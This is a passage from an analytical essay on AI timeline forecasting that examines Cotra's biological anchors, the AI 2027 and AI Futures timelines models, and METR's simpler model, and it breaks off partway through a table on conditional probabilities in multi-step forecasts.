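The "most aggressive" row includes the superforecasters' uncertainty by combining their 5th percentile for price with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress. If the three inputs were independent, the chance of all of them being that favourable at once would be far below 5%. Yet this combination still gives a later median than Cotra's single values. The superforecasters supplied distributions, but centred them too low and made them too narrow.

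### How fast effective compute grew

In 2025 John Crox published a report card comparing the inputs of Tom Davidson's 2023 model with data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model builds on Cotra's and adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used Crox's comparison to judge Cotra's report too.

Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra's model left out. Her forecasts of spending and prices were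 fairly close.

Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, and found that the amount halved every 16 months. She also considered a summary of older work on other kinds of software, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than most of this evidence suggested, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built.

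That argument was sensible, but later research supported the opposite conclusion. It found that the measured speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, and that progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet made the easy improvements, than on tasks that have become easy, such as matching AlexNet.

The following table shows how much the growth rate matters by applying T = G / g to a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. This is roughly the gap between the largest runs of 2020, which used about 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP.

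| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median inputs | 2.0-fold | 40 |
| Cotra's inputs after 2025, before any ceiling | 2.6-fold | 28 |
| Cotra and Davidson, as Alexander summarises them | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| The same, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Epoch AI's data, as used by Crox | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

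Counting 21.6 years from 2020 gives a date in the early 2040s, not 2052. The single figure of 3.6 simplifies Cotra's assumptions, in which spending doubles every six months until 2025, then doubles much more slowly until it reaches a ceiling. Comparing 3.6 with 10.7 therefore understates the gap between forecast and outcome.

At the old rate, 11.7 years of growth would cover only 6.5 of the 12 orders of magnitude. Underestimating growth thus had the same effect on the date as overestimating the compute requirement about 300,000-fold. Cotra had put most of her effort into the requirement, but the growth rate needed the same care. Alexander notes that the extreme anchors for the requirement roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon network would hardly change the forecast. But Hadshar points out that shifting the whole distribution up or down would change it a great deal.

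The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to seeing this early on. He argued that the model's apparent complexity hid its dependence on one or two inputs, above all Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. He also warned, in an aside that proved more important than his main argument, against trusting a forecast of algorithmic progress based on a single paper about image classifiers.

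Epoch AI's current estimates of growth are higher still, with central values of five-fold a year for physical compute and tenfold a year for algorithms and data. Together these give 50-fold growth a year, which would close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in about 7 years. The 10.7-fold growth in Crox's comparison is now near the bottom of the range implied by Epoch AI's interval for algorithms.

The choice between these rates affects estimates of both current effective compute and its future growth. If algorithms have become 3 times as efficient each year since 2020, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and 10.7-fold annual growth would reach a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP in about five years. If the factor is 10, the same run is equivalent to 10³³ FLOP, and 50-fold annual growth would reach the requirement in a little over a year. In that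 case, however, developers have already passed the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors without building transformative AI.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence. Alexander takes this as evidence that the structure was sound, since many people in the field now expect that date. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because their date is also a forecast and models like this one may have influenced it. Cotra's growth rate, by contrast, could be checked against measurements, which showed that it was wrong.

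### Whether distributions would have helped

Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used distributions for the growth inputs, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as crucial, and the forecast would have given more probability to very early dates. We can test how much more probability those dates would have received.

Growth of 3.6-fold a year is 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, and growth of 10.7-fold is 1.03, or 1.85 times as much. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given annual growth in orders of magnitude a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.556. The chance of growth at least as fast as 10.7-fold a year would have been about 6% if one standard deviation were a factor of 1.5, and about 19% if it were a factor of 2.

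A fuller forecast also includes uncertainty about the requirement. Cotra's six anchor medians, with her weights, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, and each anchor has some spread of its own. The table uses an assumed normal distribution for the gap, with a mean of 12 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 4.

| Uncertainty about the growth exponent | Chance of crossing within 11.7 years |
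|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| One standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 | 15% |
| One standard deviation is a factor of 2 | 24% |

This supports the commenter who answered Barnett. A one-in-four chance of a crossing by about 2032 would have justified much more urgent preparation than a one-in-twelve chance. But the median wait changes by only about a year, because the distribution is still centred on the old growth rate, so a reader who wanted one date would have been misled almost as badly as before.

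A forecaster in 2020 would probably also have chosen too narrow a range. The natural choice would have been the range of published halving times for algorithms, from 13 to 36 months. But a threefold gain each year means a halving time of about 7.6 months, well below that range. Even a careful distribution built from all the evidence Cotra cited would have given little probability to what happened, unless the forecaster had deliberately allowed for the evidence being unrepresentative.

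### Drawing the growth rate once or every year

Replacing a fixed growth rate with a distribution also requires choosing how often to draw from it. Suppose the gap is exactly 12 orders of magnitude and the growth exponent has a median of 0.556, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5. If each Monte Carlo run uses a single exponent throughout, the 90% range for the time to close the gap is 11 to 42 years. If each run draws an independent exponent every year, the range shrinks to about 17 to 23 years, because fast and slow years average out. The chance of closing the gap within 12 years falls from about 7% to less than one in 10,000.

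The median also falls, from 21.6 years to about 20, because a run's average growth over many years approaches the mean of the growth distribution, and a lognormal's mean is higher than its median.

A single draw suits a forecaster who doesn't know the long-run trend, while yearly draws suit one who knows the trend but expects good and bad years. Cotra misjudged the trend, since algorithmic progress was consistently faster than she assumed. Sampling progress separately each year would have produced a distribution that looked careful but was almost as overconfident as a point estimate.

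Hobbhahn's suggestion of distributions that change over time needs something in between. Each simulation run can draw a long-run growth rate once, add some variation from year to year, and let the long-run rate drift or change abruptly at a random date. Alexander identifies one such abrupt change around 2010, when the compute used in the largest training runs began to grow much faster. Cotra's ceilings on spending and algorithms also make growth change over time, but they take effect at fixed levels, so they add no uncertainty of their own.

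### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the approach in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant and that could not be modelled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, however much they spent on engines, but people could by 1920.

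Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did, though he gave few numbers. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

The anchors lend some support to the first part of the objection. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors are both estimates of the computation that produced a human brain, and their medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart. If two reasonable readings of the same biological fact can differ so widely, biology doesn't narrow the answer much. The date then depends mainly on the weights given to the anchors, and those weights are opinions about machine learning.

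Karnofsky argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that a wide range can still be useful. He accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method, but values it for the limits it sets. If even the compute needed to repeat evolution would become affordable within the century, someone who expects AI to take several centuries has to explain why that much compute would not be enough. The argument works better against very late dates than against early ones, because developers could discover a method tomorrow that needs far less compute than any anchor suggests.

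A commenter on Cotra's release note defended the framework on different grounds, arguing that it assumes very little. Someone who believes that data is the bottleneck can move the requirement distribution upwards and replace algorithmic progress with a forecast of data collection. But if changing the inputs can produce 2030, 2050 or 2090, people who disagree about the date can't use the framework to settle the matter, only to find out which input they disagree about.

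The record so far favours Cotra on the prediction of a new paradigm. Alexander finds that progress up to early 2026 came mostly from larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency, with no break comparable to the invention of the aeroplane. The closest candidate is a change around 2024, when models arrived that use more computation to reason before they answer, but he thinks this change was too small to explain the forecast's error.

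Yudkowsky did better on the date. He reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first, so AI would come early whether or not deep learning was enough. Existing methods then improved faster than Cotra had assumed. Cotra's curve allowed for only one route at a fixed speed, while Yudkowsky's argument allowed for two routes to an early date and so holds even if one of them fails.

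## When the equation is wrong: the AI 2027 model and its successors

Cotra's date came out late mainly because she set one input, the pace of algorithmic progress, too low. A forecast can also fail when every input is reasonable but the equation that combines them is wrong. Uncertainty about the inputs is called parameter uncertainty, and uncertainty about the equation is called structural uncertainty. Monte Carlo sampling covers only parameter uncertainty because every run uses the same equation, so a million draws give a smooth distribution even if the equation is wrong.

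The AI 2027 scenario relies on a timelines model whose authors published the code in April 2025. Critics found that one assumption about the shape of a curve largely determined the model's forecast, and the authors have since rebuilt the model.

### A trend in the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. If a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025.

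The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended this trend to a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated the required horizon at about 10 years of human work, and his co-author estimated it at six weeks.

Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a constant rate (exponential growth), a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. The model drew the doubling time and most other inputs from lognormal distributions, then shortened the resulting time to account for AI speeding up AI research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for his co-author.

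### Forty-five months to infinity

The write-up described the superexponential curve in words. A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out the equation. At the median setting the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so the time for n doublings is a geometric series:

**tₙ = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months**

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, or around January 2029. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

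The 45 months does not depend on the starting horizon or the required one. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a horizon of 10 working years, or about 20,000 hours, before allowing for AI-assisted research.

| Each doubling takes | Months from a 15-minute start | Months from a 15-nanosecond start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 37 | 45 |
| The same time | 73 | 234 |
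| 10% more time | 168 | about 6,400 |

Changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds makes it 60 billion times shorter. This adds more than 13 years to the exponential forecast but only eight months to the superexponential one.

A reader ran the same test on the full model. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. Lifland first replied that the model was sensitive to the starting horizon, since the median had moved from 2027 to 2035. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. He had chosen the 10% with current AI in mind, and would have thought such a steep curve much less likely if AI could manage only far shorter tasks. The model treated the starting horizon and the steepness of the curve as unrelated, though they should have varied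 together.

The end of the curve is strange too. On the median settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. Titotal asked what could improve an AI that much so quickly, since neither its data nor its computing power would change noticeably. AI-assisted research can't explain the jump, because the model adds that speed-up separately.

Lifland defended the curve's general shape to Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He argued that if AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon will by definition be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also argued that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Someone who can complete a 100-year task therefore needs to learn little more to complete a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute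 tasks requires many new skills.

Both arguments support a curve that steepens at some point, but they don't imply that it had begun to steepen by 2025 or that the right figure is 10% per doubling.

### What the sampling held fixed

The original model drew the first doubling time from a distribution with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. In the superexponential branch, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after ten times the first doubling time, which gives an 80% interval of 25 to 90 months. Every run in that branch reached infinity because the 10% was fixed. Lifland told Filan that he had picked that figure because it seemed roughly reasonable. The model also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements have wide error bars.

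The fixed 10% reduction in each successive doubling time mattered about as much as the initial doubling time, which the model sampled. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching a 10-year horizon takes 73 months with no speedup, 68 if each doubling takes 1% less time than the last, 51 at 5%, 37 at 10% and 22 at 20%. The longest of these waits is 3.3 times the shortest, while moving the initial doubling time across its 80% interval changes the wait by a factor of 3.6.

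Titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. In the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. In the other, the growth rate rises steadily but the horizon stays finite. The two fit almost equally well, so the data couldn't show which was right, yet by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

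Mixing the three curves also meant that greater uncertainty about the slower branches could make the median forecast earlier. If every run in the 45% superexponential branch finishes before any other run, the overall median falls where another 5% of all runs have finished, which is the 9th percentile of the remaining 55%. If those remaining runs have a lognormal wait with a median of 10 years and a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5, the overall median is 5.8 years. Widening the standard deviation to a factor of 2 lowers the overall median to 4 years.

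The authors preferred a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, and adds the time needed to cross the remaining gaps between that test and real work. For this method, titotal used median values as an approximation and noted its limits, because the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians. For example, if two independent gaps each have a median of 6 months and a standard deviation of a factor of 3, the median total is about 15 months, not 12. The medians of the model's six gaps add up to 24.5 months, so the median time to cross all six was longer than that.

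The first step of this method also had a structural problem. AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and assumed that it would level off at 2.0, above the 1.5 estimated for the best humans. The authors tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found little effect on the date. But with any ceiling below 1.5, AI would never match the best humans, and when titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the scores had already nearly reached it. The authors replied that a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense when known solutions score 1.0. That is a fair answer, but they had still tested only ceilings above 1.5. The simulation didn't use the fitted dates anyway, because each forecaster had entered a range of dates by judgement.

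### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps researchers will bring better AI sooner, which will help them more. The 2025 model represented this feedback with a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic research. The multiplier started at about 1.1 and grew exponentially as AI approached the superhuman coder milestone. As a result, growth was faster than exponential even in the branch labelled exponential.

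When Titotal projected the multiplier back to 2022, it fell well below 1, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down before they began to use it. The projection also implied that research had become about 66% faster since then, whereas one of the model's creators had estimated a gain of 3% to 30%. As a simple fix, a commenter suggested counting human and AI contributions to progress separately and letting only the AI contribution grow exponentially. The AI contribution would then shrink toward zero going back in time, leaving only the human one.

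Lifland and his co-authors later found a bigger mistake. As Lifland explained to Filan, they had assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, software will keep improving twice as fast, even though improvements get harder to find. An AI that could make today's research a million times faster would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their best possible efficiency.

In the successor model, research adds to an accumulated stock, which must grow by b orders of magnitude for each tenfold gain in software efficiency. Each tenfold gain also makes AI better at choosing experiments, which raises research effort by m orders of magnitude. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating without more chips only if m is greater than b. With m = 1 and b = 2, for instance, it does not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find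 them.

The equation for the speed-up is also in doubt. METR (2026) considers how much faster research becomes when AI multiplies the amount of code researchers produce by M. If they spend a share s of their time coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else, Cobb-Douglas, a standard formula from economics, gives a speed-up of Mˢ. Cobb-Douglas assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, assumes that it can't, so the rest of the work takes as long as before and the speed-up is 1 / (1 − s + s/M). The table shows the results if researchers spend half their time coding.

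| Increase in code output | Speed-up, Cobb-Douglas | Speed-up, Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 2.0 |

The formulas differ moderately at present levels and enormously at the levels that matter for a forecast. Sampling M and s in one formula, however widely, would not reveal the results in the other formula's column.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

The AI 2027 team paid titotal a $500 bounty and accepted several of the criticisms. They dropped one argument for the superexponential curve and agreed that the RE-Bench step was inconsistent with the rest of the model and perhaps unnecessary. They also apologised for a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 forecast, because its curve was drawn by making each doubling 15% shorter than the last and did not come from the model. A revision dated May 2025 already sampled this percentage and let some runs turn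 superexponential later. It moved Lifland's median for the time horizon method from 2027 to 2029, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2052.

The AI 2027 forecasters rejected the idea that a model should leave out whatever the data can't yet confirm. Lifland argued that forecasts of AI timelines are important, that making them requires estimating several inputs by intuition, and that publishing the estimates lets others see and improve the reasoning. He considered the model the least bad one available. One commenter replied that being the least bad doesn't make a forecast good, and that if a curve is very sensitive to its settings and forecasters pick the settings that feel right, they might as well draw it by hand.

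Lifland's argument is a good reason to publish a model. Titotal could find the mistakes only because the code was public, and nobody could have checked a hunch that way. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that some of the criticisms were useful in building the next version. But Lifland's argument is a weaker reason to believe the dates. A median of 2027 from this model largely restated the authors' opinion about the shape of the curve, and readers who saw the simulations could easily have taken it for independent evidence.

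### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's successor, the *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), relates the time horizon to the logarithm of effective compute instead of the calendar, so the trend slows if companies' spending on chips or staff grows more slowly. Lifland now gives a 90% chance to some superexponential growth, and the model samples its strength. To choose a range for that strength, he first wrote down how hard various jumps in task length seemed to him, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve.

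With Lifland's median inputs, the old superexponential curve gives January 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, and the new model gives December 2031. The project breaks down the difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Years later |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI-assisted research before the superhuman coder | 2 |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 |
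| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 |

The first change includes the correction for diminishing returns and a bug fix. New evidence that horizons had grown more slowly than expected accounts for only about 0.6 years. Lifland's original 80% interval did extend to 2039, so the wide inputs gave some protection. Even so, repairing the equation moved the median more than eight months of observing AI did.

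The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If Kokotajlo replaces his superexponential trend with an exponential one and changes nothing else, full automation of coding comes in 2034 instead of 2029. If he also uses the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date is 2030. He prefers the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but doubts that the recent acceleration is evidence for it. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, and companies had just begun to spend heavily on a new kind of training, which they can't keep expanding at the same pace.

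The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. The group now forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, defined as the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

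Nobody knows the right value for that requirement, and it may not be a well-defined quantity. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Such an AI would far exceed Kokotajlo's one-year requirement on the 50% measure and fall far short of it on the 90% measure. METR may also be unable to provide the data needed to distinguish the curves. When Filan recorded the interview, the latest 50% horizon was about 14 hours and METR's tasks were nearly too easy.

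For these reasons, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive in its latest update, from August 2026. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates the leading company's revenue. Each forecaster now weights the three methods and mixes the results, with the most weight on the speed-up method. The forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

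The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, especially as he chose the inputs without calculating the results in his head, but the methods aren't independent. All three feed into the same model of how effective compute grows, and the same people chose the inputs for each. The team admits that it may have unknowingly favoured its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before he set his inputs for the speed-up method.

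### METR's model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that changing one of them, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could define time horizons well enough to determine the parameter's value. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters, doesn't use time horizons, and took about 15 hours to build.

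The model has two equations. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency S improves, and the second the fraction f of AI research that AI can do:

**S′ = (L / (1 − f))ᵅ × Cᶻ × S¹⁻ᵝ**

**f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)ᵛ)**

L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. As AI takes over a larger fraction f of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so their labour counts for 1 / (1 − f) times as much. The exponents α and z set how much labour and computing power contribute. The higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find. CS is effective compute, and E is the amount of it at which AI can do half the tasks. f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, and no quantity in the model can become infinite at a fixed date.

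| Input | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Fraction f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + z) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + z | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvements, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Growth of C | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slower |

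Kwa calls these values educated guesses. He drew the uncertain ones independently from triangular distributions, which rise to a peak and fall to zero at the bounds. The median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research is in 2032.

In the sensitivity analysis, Kwa varied one input at a time while sampling the others. Only β and 1/v had large effects. The median moves to 2034 if β is 0.9, and to 2036 only if 1/v is above about 3.6. 1/v matters so much because, under the second equation, going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99 raised to the power 1/v. That is about 3 orders of magnitude at the bottom of the range for 1/v and 8.4 at the top.

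A developer of the AI Futures Model objected that Kwa's model gives an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view is more uncertain than his model, but the two disagreed about whether measuring how much AI speeds up researchers would narrow the range. Kwa argued that even rough figures help. If AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation is already moving quickly along its S-curve, and at a constant pace along that curve it would reach 99% in late 2031. The developer thought the evidence for both figures was too thin to support this. Better evidence may be hard to get, because METR now struggles to find programmers willing to work without AI for comparison.

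The criticism that the model's output is too narrow seems right, and the table shows one cause. The model fixes the growth of software efficiency at fivefold a year, whereas Epoch AI's 80% interval for a similar quantity runs from twofold to fiftyfold. With the other inputs at their midpoints, 99% automation requires about 6.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute than AI had in January 2026. If C and S kept growing at their current rates, AI would reach that level in autumn 2031, close to the sampled median. If S grew twofold a year, the date would be late 2034, and if it grew fiftyfold, about the start of 2029.

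The other cause is the model's structure. Kwa wrote that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. His model includes neither possibility, so none of its runs can show what would happen in those cases.

### Ways to test a structure

The easiest way to test a model is to try extreme inputs. A forecaster can set the starting horizon to a billionth of its value, or the requirement to a trillion years, and check whether the new date makes sense. This takes minutes and would have exposed the problem with the 45-month figure before publication.

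Testing a model against past years takes longer but uses real data. The AI Futures Model now starts its simulation in the 2010s, and its developers use the historical record to estimate how quickly improvements get harder to find. A good match with the past isn't enough to validate a model, as titotal's two fitted curves show, and it is hardest to get for the mechanisms that matter most. Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier years but thought it probably wasn't feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

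Changing the equation itself also helps show how much the forecast depends on it. Titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data, but did not endorse any of them.

| Curve | Reaches a 6-week horizon | Reaches a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
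| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth rate that rises steadily | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

A forecaster can give each curve a weight and draw a curve at random in every run, along with the other inputs. The weights are opinions, but readers can see them and forecasters can revise them as evidence comes in. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected even the automated coder to arrive later, so the first curve should have lost most of its weight by then.

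No list of curves is complete, so forecasters should give some weight to possibilities they haven't thought of. The August update corrected an omission of this kind. Until then, the forecasting model had assumed that AI companies could use a better algorithm immediately, when they have to train a new AI model first.

The group makes this allowance by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the 2025 model, whose benchmarks-and-gaps median was 2028, and was later glad he had. According to a post by the AI Futures Project, Lifland thinks his biggest difference with Kokotajlo, apart from the inputs, is one of intuition. When Kokotajlo extrapolates the progress of coding agents, 2027 or 2028 feels right to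 him but too soon to Lifland.

In August, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. A third forecaster in the group thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would have reached roughly the same figures by giving the model 80% weight and an unknown, slower process 20% weight, if the slower process had a 20% chance of success by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Writing the adjustment as a mixture makes it easier to question, because someone who disagrees can say whether they object to the 20% weight or to the slower process.

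## Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several steps

In some forecasts, the forecaster lists events that must all happen, such as a technical breakthrough and the absence of a major war, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. These forecasts contain no compute requirement or growth rate. A distribution is much less useful for a yes-or-no event than for a quantity, so there is less reason to draw each probability from one, as a forecaster might with the factors of the Drake equation.

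### A distribution over a probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a technical step has either a 20% or an 80% chance of success, and considers the two equally likely. The chance that it succeeds is the average, 50%, and someone who simply said 50% would accept the same bets. If p is the unknown chance of an event,

**P(event) = E[p]**

The mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. Replacing each step's probability with a distribution that has the same mean therefore leaves the forecast unchanged, however wide the distributions are.

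This is consistent with the toy model of the galaxy, where the best guesses gave the right answer for any single star. Sampling the model's nine factors greatly raised the chance of an empty galaxy because the same unknown chance p applied to all 100 billion stars, and the chance that all of them are empty is a steeply curved function of p. Because history happens only once, a forecast of whether transformative AI arrives by a certain year is like a forecast about one star.

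### Ten steps to 2043

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, which they put at $25 an hour. This threshold is demanding because it excludes both superhuman AI that costs too much and cheap AI that does only some jobs well.

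"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten events and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones happen. In the paper, "derailment" means a disruption severe enough to delay transformative AGI beyond 2043.

| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs under $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
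| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the list of steps makes it easier to see the many futures in which AI makes great progress but still falls short. For example, AI might be able to do almost any job, but factories might be unable to make enough chips to run it. People who ask only whether such AI will exist by 2043 can easily overlook these futures. The two forecasters' own estimate was much lower than their intuition had suggested. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%.

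The two forecasters also acknowledged that almost any product of ten probabilities will be small. The steps must average about 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. The forecasters named two errors that could make the result unfairly low: ignoring alternative routes and failing to take account of the earlier successes. They believed they had avoided both. The steps don't assume any particular algorithm, and the 46% for chips and power is much higher than the figure they would give without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. Ten steps can also give a high product, since ten at 95% each multiply to 60%. The forecasters expected substantially higher odds after 2043.

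The answer is very sensitive to the inputs, though. Halving the chance of failure at every step raises it from 0.4% to 12%.

### Conditional probabilities

In the forum discussion of the forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reader objected that the steps are positively correlated, so their joint probability is higher than the product. The forecasters agreed about the correlation but replied that their numbers already included it. In principle this is a complete answer, because the following rule holds however strongly the events depend on one another:

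**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)**

The vertical bar means "given". The rule works only if the second number is the chance of B in a world where A has happened, and people find such worlds hard to imagine.

For example, much of the 30% risk of derailment by war concerned a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Another commenter pointed out that if chip production has already grown massively, as the fifth step requires, Taiwan probably matters much less. One of the forecasters called this a great criticism and accepted that they may have relied too much on where factories are today. Similarly, the commenter argued that strict regulation would probably have slowed the development of algorithms and chips, so a world that has passed the first five steps is less likely to have it.

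A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, each of ten steps has a 0.9 chance of success, and in the slow world each has a 0.3 chance. Within each world the steps are independent. The average chance for every step is 0.6, and 0.6¹⁰ is 0.6%. The correct answer averages over the worlds:

**½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ = 17.4%**

Nearly all of the probability that every step happens comes from the fast world. Multiplying the steps' average probabilities gives an answer 29 times too low, because it treats the world as fast or slow independently at each step.

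Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one is conditional on the success of the earlier steps. If the first step succeeds, the fast world becomes three times as likely as the slow one, because success was three times as probable in the fast world. The chance of the second step is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Each further success is more evidence for the fast world.

| Step | Chance of being in the fast world | Chance that this step succeeds | Running product |
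|---|---|---|---|
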